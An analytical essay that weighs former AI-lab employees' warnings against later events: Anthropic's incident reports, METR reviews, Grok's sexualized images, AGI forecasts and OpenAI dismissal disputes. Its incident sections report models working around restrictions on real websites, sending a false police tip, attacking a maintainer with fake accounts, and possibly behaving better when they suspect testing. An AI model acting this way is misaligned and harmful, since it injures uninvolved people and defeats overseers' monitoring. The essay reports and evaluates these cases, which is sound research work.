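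Anthropic later took its most costly step, pausing the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote on November 30 that the pause was meant to let safety and security keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that always put competition first would be unlikely to do this shortly after filing to go public. But Coxon's complaint was about what the labs were building, and Anthropic can still train stronger models and use them internally during the pause.

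### What the fall incident reports added

Shortly after Coxon left, Anthropic published a longer assessment of the summer's incidents that corrected its first account. It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed because its July search overlooked some transcripts. In July it had also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It now withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

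Mythos 5 was the worst case. Anthropic reran the model from midway points in its transcript, with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Mowshowitz reports that the company had also told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration best explained the incidents, a position it later walked back.

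On October 9, Anthropic reported further unintended actions during testing and internal use. Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable."

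The UK AI Security Institute's October analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, is more independent because the institute ran the test itself. In July, Mythos 5 had submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not reduce how often it attacked, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

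These reports corroborate Marks's statement that researchers have no reliable way to align their models, and they make Coxon's fear of more powerful systems easier to understand. They are weaker evidence about his accusations against the companies, because even a careful lab could leave an internet connection open by mistake. To tie an incident to the race, investigators would need to find that somebody had skipped a check to save time. The harm was also limited. Anthropic found no model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task, coordinating with other models or trying to evade oversight, and it had removed the safeguards against hacking that its released products have.

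### METR's review of October 20

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers February to July 2026, raised the company's rating of the danger that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating covers catastrophic harm from a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide.

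METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

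Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" seems to refer to the danger from future, more powerful AI. Two days after resigning, he said that AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it grew more powerful, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"*. The agreement that risk was low would qualify his warning if he had meant that Anthropic's models could already cause a catastrophe.

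METR's reason for agreeing, that the models' abilities are limited, supports him. That protection weakens as a lab makes its models more able, which Anthropic is trying to do as fast as it responsibly can. If abilities grow and the methods for detecting misalignment don't improve, METR's argument for low risk will eventually fail, perhaps without anyone noticing when. METR did not say that this would happen by 2030, or that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

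Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review covers only Anthropic, so it can't be used to test what Coxon wrote about OpenAI.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is the later evidence closest to Coxon's phrase about self-improving systems, and it suggests that Anthropic may have been further along than it had recognized.

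### Former xAI staff and the Grok images

xAI's former employees made a cruder accusation. In February 2026, when several engineers and two co-founders were leaving, The Verge quoted two people who had already left. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The other said that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Both were anonymous, and other outlets that repeated the quotations added no new witnesses. Musk replied on X, the social network he had merged with xAI, that safety was everyone's job and not the work of a separate department. He was rejecting the idea that xAI neglected safety, but his answer nearly concedes that it had no strong team devoted to it.

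The scandal had begun in late December 2025, when users of X started asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. Even if its estimate were several times too high, Grok would still have made hundreds of thousands of sexualized images.

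Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it refused illegal requests. xAI first restricted image-making on X to paying users. Days later it said it had blocked Grok on X from putting real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The restrictions confirm that the earlier safeguards were inadequate, and show that xAI could tighten them within weeks once governments objected.

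Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12. California's attorney general began one on January 14 and soon ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European Commission opened a formal case on January 26. None of these steps is a finding that xAI broke the law. The Commission's case bears most directly on the former employees' claim because it concerns whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. Proof that nobody assessed those risks would be far better evidence of abandoned safety work than the images are, since a lab with a working safety team can still release a bad feature.

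The dates matter here, as they do for Coxon. Grok's images appeared before The Verge's article and had probably shaped its sources' view of xAI, so the scandal cannot count as later confirmation. It still makes their account more believable, because a company with a strong safety team would be unlikely to miss such an obvious misuse.

xAI's published documents, including the limit on lying that it did not apply to its coding model, do not settle the matter. Its safety framework and its late model card for Grok 4 both date from August 2025, so somebody was doing safety work that summer. The documents cannot show who was left to do it six months later.

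Outside evaluation does little to settle the claims about xAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents used inside the labs, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI. The evidence confirms that Grok's image safeguards were weak, but the broader claim that xAI had abandoned safety work remains disputed.

### What a count of incidents can show

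Anthropic reported more incidents than most labs in 2026, but that does not mean it is the most dangerous. It began searching only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. The two affected organizations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, so if Anthropic had not looked, it would probably have had no publicly known incidents.

The company's two searches also show how little a rate means when the method changes.

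| | July search | Later, wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Incidents found | 3 | 4 |
| Test runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Transcripts searched for each run involved | About 23,500 | About 69 million |

The number of known incidents involving Claude rose over the two months, even though the rate in the bottom row fell by a factor of nearly 3,000. The rate fell because Anthropic had added many transcripts from other kinds of work, most of which gave a model little opportunity to break into anything.

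Comparing labs by their incident counts is just as likely to mislead. Suppose two labs each have 20 incidents in a year. One searches all its records, finds 16 and publishes them, while the other checks a tenth of its records and finds 2. Judged by those counts, the more careful lab will appear eight times worse.

People at the labs see very little of what their models do. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's own figures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50 of them. They also found that companies' disclosures of how far they have handed research over to AI are voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute.

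A disclosed incident is still good evidence that it happened, because a company has little reason to invent one. The number of disclosed incidents is therefore a minimum for how many occurred. Repeated tests are better for judging whether models are improving, because every model faces the same situation. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But the company warned that behavior in a simulation might not carry over to the real world.

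Outside evaluators, including those who now work inside the labs, can see more but cannot always publish it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

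## Forecasts made on leaving, compared with events

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is also relevant to predictions researchers made after leaving OpenAI. In 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner each said human-level AI might arrive by about 2027. In February 2026, Hitzig warned that advertising would push ChatGPT toward exploiting what users confide in it.

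An employee can know whether a safety review took place, but not what will happen in 2027. The forecasts about technology also relied less on inside knowledge than readers might assume. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness* that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Saunders pointed to a test result that OpenAI had announced months after he resigned. Kokotajlo had published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like" a year before OpenAI hired him. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten praised that forecast as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, though he was by then working with Kokotajlo.

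### A scoring rule

Readers can fairly score a forecast only if it includes both an outcome and a date. They should score the original wording, because changing the date makes it a new forecast. If the forecast also includes a probability, one result cannot refute it. An event with a 50 percent chance fails to happen half the time, and readers would need dozens of such forecasts to judge whether a forecaster's percentages were any good.

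Kokotajlo made two predictions in June 2024, and only one of them meets this standard. He told *The New York Times* that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. He had earlier thought it might take until 2050. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or do it catastrophic harm at 70 percent, but the article gives no date for this, so no quiet year can count against it. (Coxon's warning about the end of the decade does have a date, and stays untested until then.)

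Even the first prediction is less precise than it sounds, because people disagree about what AGI is and "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The earlier deadline is less than four weeks away.

### *AI 2027* and how its authors graded it

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how a fictional company might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the odds were even, were somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's own had already moved to 2028. A median can fall later than the most likely year when the remaining probability is spread over many later years. They added a note about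 this in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings, which suggests that many readers had taken the title as a firm date.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that progress on the measurable ones was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The table gives some of the results.

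| Measure | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent then, 81 percent at the end of the year | At least six months late |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 | About four months late |
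| Growth in computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly as predicted | On time |
| The leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | A closer race than predicted |

The authors scored their own predictions, but they rejected a simple average, which would have given them a higher score of 75 percent. They did so because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central.

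The blog Second Thoughts objected, with good reason at the time, that even 65 percent was generous. It argued that the figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's speedup of AI research was only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted. The *AI 2027* side replied that the leading labs' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That is fair evidence that AI is useful, but customers can pay a great deal for a coding assistant that does little to speed up research.

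### The revision of November 2026

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again. At the start of 2026, his median for full automation of coding was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he still gave only even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

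Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. From METR's figures, they estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put this speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, the speedup had been among the measures running behind the scenario.

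This supports the original forecast but casts doubt on the group's methods. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speedup by November. If AGI does arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo's 2024 statement will look more accurate than the more careful modeling that followed.

The new forecast also relies heavily on one investigation of one company. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similarly alarming conclusion, but from the same METR report. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the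 draft. The two analyses therefore overlap too much to count as independent sources.

Anthropic also provided some support. Cotra reports that the company told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Companies risk lawsuits over false statements in such filings, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview, although investors also like to hear that a product is improving fast.

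Others who follow the same evidence remain doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo alongside Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20 percent chance that a runaway acceleration would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and data or the gains soon stop. METR's figures describe the start of such a process, so they cannot settle how far it would go.

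### What December 2026 does to a 50 percent forecast

On the more generous reading, Kokotajlo's 2024 statement gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. AGI has not arrived, and Kokotajlo himself still places it in the future, so the passage of time alone has made the forecast less likely to come true. If, purely for illustration, 15 of those 50 percentage points fell on dates before December 2026, removing them leaves 35 of the remaining 85 points for the next 13 months, or a 41 percent chance.

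METR's finding of a speedup is evidence in the other direction. If such a speedup is twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives in 2027 as in one where it does not, the odds rise from 35:50 to 70:50, or 58 percent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, they rise to 42:50, or 46 percent. Nobody can measure this likelihood ratio, so the evidence so far could leave the forecast a little above or a little below where it began.

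The end of 2027 will not firmly settle how good Kokotajlo's 2024 forecast was, which gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by then. Suppose a rival gave it a 10 percent chance, and a reader at first trusts both forecasters equally. If AGI does not arrive, the reader's trust in Kokotajlo should fall from 50 to about 36 percent, because he gave that result a 50 percent chance and the rival gave it 90. If AGI does arrive, that trust should rise to about 83 percent. A miss would count against him, but it would not show that 50 percent was a foolish number in 2024.

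People may also disagree about whether he missed, because they could disagree about whether the systems that exist on the last day of 2027 meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast even harder to judge, because a forecast about what is technically possible can be right even if governments or labs stop it from happening. Anthropic's pause covers only releases, so it would not stop AGI from being developed.

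### Saunders and Aschenbrenner

Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024, that it was "plausible" that a company could build AGI in "as little as three years," or by September 2027 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). His main example was OpenAI's new o1 model. OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition, which Saunders had trained for years to enter, to winning a gold medal. He added that significant gaps remained.

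Saunders testified in 2024 that AGI by September 2027 was plausible, a claim compatible with almost any result. Even if AGI arrives in 2035, an earlier arrival will still have been plausible in 2024. He has also given at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. That is more informative, but an event with a 10 percent chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. As of late 2026, his testimony looks less far-fetched than it did to many people at the time, but nothing more can be said in its favor until September 2027.

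In June 2024, two months after OpenAI reportedly dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published a bolder and more useful set of numbers. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible," which has the same weakness as Saunders's wording. But in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he also projected that the largest training clusters would grow tenfold every two years, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to a million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030.

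The computing projection has held up well. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 690,000 in late March 2026. That is about 3.5-fold growth a year, slightly faster than the 3.2-fold growth in his table. At his rate, the largest site would reach the equivalent of a million H100s by July 2026.

Electricity use has grown more slowly than he projected. The record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate it grows a little more than fivefold in two years, but he expected tenfold. Computing can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt.

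The data centers Aschenbrenner forecast arrived on time, but the giant training runs he expected in them may not have happened on schedule. A company can instead use a large site's chips to serve customers or run many smaller experiments. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before, though it was very unsure.

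His other forecasts are harder to score. He wrote that models would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 but did not say at which tasks. This is plainly true of programming by now. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which is still in the future. He also thought open models would fade as the leading labs guarded their methods. He set no firm deadline, but this looks wrong so far, since the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading labs' models.

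Aschenbrenner wrote that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a speedup of at least tenfold. METR's figure is a doubling of overall progress at one company. The speedup of about ten times that Cotra mentions is an estimate of how much faster individual researchers now work. Overall progress rises by much less because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The automation Aschenbrenner described has begun, but its effect is still several times smaller than he predicted.

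### Hitzig's warning about advertising

Hitzig made a different kind of forecast, that OpenAI would eventually break its rules on labeling advertisements and keeping them from influencing answers. Former employees should be better at forecasting how a company will behave, because they have seen what their managers reward. But her prediction fails the scoring rule only because she set no deadline, such as "within two years."

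Outsiders can still watch for signs. Any user can see whether an advertisement has a label. Researchers could test whether advertising affects the answers by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads, then counting how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser's product to each. Her main fear is much harder to check. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage cannot see whether what they said later shaped an advertisement, or whether OpenAI trained the model to keep such conversations going. Only the company's targeting and training records would show either.

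Hitzig's forecast remains untested. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and OpenAI's goal of raising daily use make her worry easier to understand, but both came before her warning, so neither can confirm it. The only later development that might produce evidence is a June 2026 subpoena from 42 state attorneys general, which demands records on how OpenAI keeps users coming back.

### Whether people who leave expect AGI sooner

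Someone who expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to give up a well-paid job over it in 2024. The researchers who quit over risk are therefore likely to be those who expect AGI soonest and fear the worst outcomes, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what the average employee believes.

Many people who stayed, though, expected much the same. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario, they noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A year later, the AI Futures Project wrote that some researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated research even sooner than it did, and were saying so both privately and publicly. Saunders said that many of his colleagues at OpenAI had said similar things.

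That reply shows that short timelines were not limited to people who quit, but it is weaker evidence that the timelines were right. A chief executive raising billions of dollars benefits from saying that AGI is near. People who think AGI is far off are also less likely to join a company trying to build it, so those who stay are a selected group too. They also talk to each other. Aschenbrenner thanked Leike, Sutskever and Karnofsky, among others, for the conversations that had formed his views. But Erdil's much later date shows that people who work at a leading lab can still disagree.

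Selection in who leaves is a reason to give these forecasts less weight before their dates arrive, but it does not affect how accurate they prove to be. Someone's reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024 will not change what AI can do at the end of 2027.

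## Claims that stayed disputed and cases where the company's account held

Some disputes between labs and former staff are only about why someone left, which does not affect whether that person's forecasts come true. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Ryan Beiermeister in 2026 after each had raised concerns inside the company, and it denies that the concerns were the reason. People still disagree about why OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI has a plausible account of all three events, and on some points the evidence supports it.

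### Aschenbrenner's claim about security

Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep its key secrets from a foreign government and that his dismissal was politically motivated. The evidence about security is much better than the evidence about the dismissal, though people often treat the two as a single claim.

In July 2024 *The New York Times* revealed a break-in that OpenAI had kept from the public, in an article that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two unnamed people who knew about the incident said that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

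OpenAI executives told the staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI. After the break-in, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

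The break-in shows that an outsider could read technical discussions, but not that anyone could have stolen a model. Two months after the article, Saunders told the Senate that for long periods he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed the access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His testimony fits Aschenbrenner's claim better than the hack does, because Aschenbrenner was worried about foreign agents infiltrating the company and, if Saunders was right, a spy agency needed to recruit or impersonate only one of those engineers.

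Saunders described something he could have done himself, so he did not need to rely on Aschenbrenner's account. But the two had worked on the same team and probably talked about security. Saunders also gave no dates for the weaknesses and did not say that anyone had exploited them.

OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the *Times* that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. It had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its new safety and security committee. It could not take some precautions against infiltration because federal and California law forbid employers to reject people over their nationality. Knight said OpenAI needed the best people, and that this "comes with some risks."

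The executives' decision to treat the hack as minor was also easier to defend then than it would be now. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that the theft of her own company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. By September 2026, OpenAI was rating one of its models "critical" for cyber risk, and the theft of a model like that would be far more serious. Even in 2023, though, keeping the hack from the FBI meant that no law enforcement agency could check OpenAI's belief about who the hacker was.

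None of these replies contradicts Saunders, because a company can invest in security for years and still leave a flaw in its access controls. The weaknesses are therefore corroborated. Fortune (2024) reported another flaw that week in an OpenAI app, which the company fixed by encrypting users' conversations. That flaw concerned customers' privacy and has little to do with stolen models.

It is less clear that OpenAI's security was unusually bad. Labs still could not meet RAND's highest standard of protection against theft in 2026, so probably none could have kept out a determined government in 2023. Showing that OpenAI was more careless than its rivals would require comparing their defenses at the time.

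### Why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner lost his job in the spring of 2024. By his account, OpenAI said it was firing him for leaking information. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois did not mention a leak in her statement to the *Times*. She said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised while working there and that "this did not lead to his separation," but that it disagreed with many of the claims he had made about its work since leaving.

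OpenAI's position is stronger than it may look. The reason Aschenbrenner reported for his dismissal, leaking confidential information, has nothing to do with his memo to the board, and most companies would treat such a leak as serious. OpenAI has also dismissed other people for leaking, including the three researchers it accused in 2026 of sharing information with an outside safety organization. And if Aschenbrenner sent his memo soon after the break-in, OpenAI kept him on for about a year afterward, which would be slow for a reprisal.

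But a company can have more than one reason for firing someone. Managers who resented the memo might have punished a leak that they would have overlooked in a colleague. The 2026 dismissals do not rule this out, because they also involved safety researchers. OpenAI may be strict about all leaks, or only about leaks by people who criticize its safety work. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what happened to employees who leaked product plans or gossip.

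Whether the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal remains disputed. The best evidence would be the messages between the managers who made the decision, whatever he shared, and the rules that applied to it.

### The review of Altman's firing

The directors who fired Altman in November 2023 demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving the board, Ronan Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee it. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December.

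The review finished the following March. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. It looked into management and governance problems that people had raised with those directors, and others that it found itself.

WilmerHale concluded that Altman was fired because of a loss of trust between him and the directors. It found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted the decision, and neither had the speed of its work or the state of its finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond, and that they had the authority to fire him but his conduct "did not mandate removal." Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

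These findings count against the view that the directors fired Altman because a particular product frightened them. Toner's later testimony that they had no single reason supports OpenAI's account on this point.

The findings do much less to address the former directors' actual complaint, that Altman misled them. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, accurately gave their reasons for acting, but this doesn't establish that they were right about him.

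Trust and safety also overlap more than OpenAI's summary suggests. The directors believed they could not trust Altman's assurances about safety approvals, among other things, and that is a safety concern even if they had no unsafe product in mind. McCauley testified that doubts about the nonprofit board's oversight of the business were growing just as she expected the stakes for AI safety to become "a lot higher," Piedmont Exedra reported.

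Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' account in a 2024 reply in *The Economist*. They wrote that the review had found no AI safety concern that required replacing Altman, and that he had been highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with them. Their experience is some evidence for their view, but it concerns how Altman treated a new board just after the old one had fired him for lacking candor, when he had good reason to be careful.

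In 2024, reporters wrote that WilmerHale had submitted a report and OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. Farrow and Marantz later found that the firm had delivered its findings only in oral briefings, so there was apparently no full report to publish. Farrow told The Verge that WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds, had produced hundreds of published pages. The public version of the OpenAI review was a press release of about 800 words.

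People also disagree about who received the briefings. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterward had received one. Someone with direct knowledge of the matter called that a lie. Farrow thought the statement was untrue but acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

A company that commissions a review can influence which questions the lawyers ask and how much the public learns. Here the lawyers answered to two directors whom, according to Farrow, Altman had helped to install, and OpenAI published the summary. One of its main conclusions is also a weak defense of Altman, because a chief executive's conduct can justify firing him without requiring it. Because there is no written report, outsiders can't check whether the summary omits something damaging, or see what the lawyers made of Toner's claim that Altman had told the directors about safety approvals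 that were never given.

Even so, the review deserves weight. WilmerHale saw far more of the evidence than any journalist had at the time, spoke to people on both sides, and had a reputation to protect. It also found that the directors were within their rights and had stated their reasons accurately, which lawyers who wanted only to clear Altman would hardly have said.

OpenAI's account of why the directors acted is therefore corroborated, at least on the narrow point that no specific product prompted the firing. Whether Altman's conduct justified the firing remains disputed. The review cannot show whether OpenAI's products were safe, because WilmerHale examined the board's decision, not the company's models.

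More written records might not have settled the dispute. Farrow described a board vote on OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company in which one director apparently wanted to vote no but was recorded as abstaining. A lawyer at the meeting had reportedly warned that a vote against could attract too much scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this. Farrow also suggested that if OpenAI goes public, its shareholders could use Delaware law to demand the records behind the WilmerHale review.

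### Beiermeister and the adult version of ChatGPT

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy and led the team that writes the rules for how people may use its products. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, which Landymore summarizes in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Before she was fired, she told colleagues she opposed "adult mode," a planned feature that would let users have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. She also believed that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak and that it was doing too little to keep adult content from teenagers.

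OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised." She denied discriminating against anyone, but in the statement the *Journal* published, she did not say that OpenAI had fired her over adult mode. Readers have mostly inferred that reason from the order of events.

Landymore hints at another explanation by noting that she had started a mentoring program for women at OpenAI and that the Trump administration was pressing companies to abandon diversity programs. But he gives no evidence linking the program to the complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* also relies on the *Journal*'s reporting, so the two articles are not independent evidence about the dismissal.

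Beiermeister was not alone in opposing adult mode, which is a point in OpenAI's favor. The company's advisory council on well-being opposed the feature unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and some employees also had doubts. If OpenAI was punishing opposition, it is odd that only one dismissal has come to light. But this is only modest evidence, because a vice president who writes the rules for the company's products can obstruct a launch in a way that an outside adviser cannot.

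OpenAI has not published the findings behind its accusation, and it has a good reason not to, since they would probably identify the colleague who complained. Beiermeister does not appear to have sued, and without a lawsuit neither side has to produce documents. The reason for her dismissal is therefore disputed and may well remain so.

Later events gave her objections more support. OpenAI announced adult mode in October 2025 for release that December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March it shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which was based on *Financial Times* reporting. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. One adviser warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach."

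OpenAI planned to check users' ages by estimating them with AI instead of asking for identification. The Decoder reported that the system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults and that there were 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million of them could have got through. The Next Web gave an error rate of about 10 percent for users in general. Either figure supports Beiermeister's worry about teenagers, and both appear to come from OpenAI's own testing. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the adult-content option still had no launch date.

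None of this shows why OpenAI fired her. She could have been right about the product and still have treated a colleague unfairly, or she could have done nothing wrong to the colleague and been fired for a reason unrelated to either.

OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode after announcing it also complicates the warning that the company puts products before safety. OpenAI said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. But some investors had also asked why it would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside," so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI listened to objections than that it gave up a profitable product for safety.

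### Departures that were not protests

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the best-known case in which the press saw an exit as a protest but the person leaving did not. *The New York Times* implied that he left so that he could criticize Google. Hinton corrected this in a post that also said Google had acted responsibly.

Hinton's praise is good evidence that he had no serious complaint, because he had just given up his job to speak freely. It is weaker evidence about Google's conduct, because he mentioned no particular decision or safety test. That makes his statement about as hard to check as Leike's remark about shiny products. Google was late in publishing its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that was nearly two years after Hinton left, so it cannot undercut what he wrote about the period before. His favorable view of Google is untested, and he made no accusation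 that later evidence could bear out.

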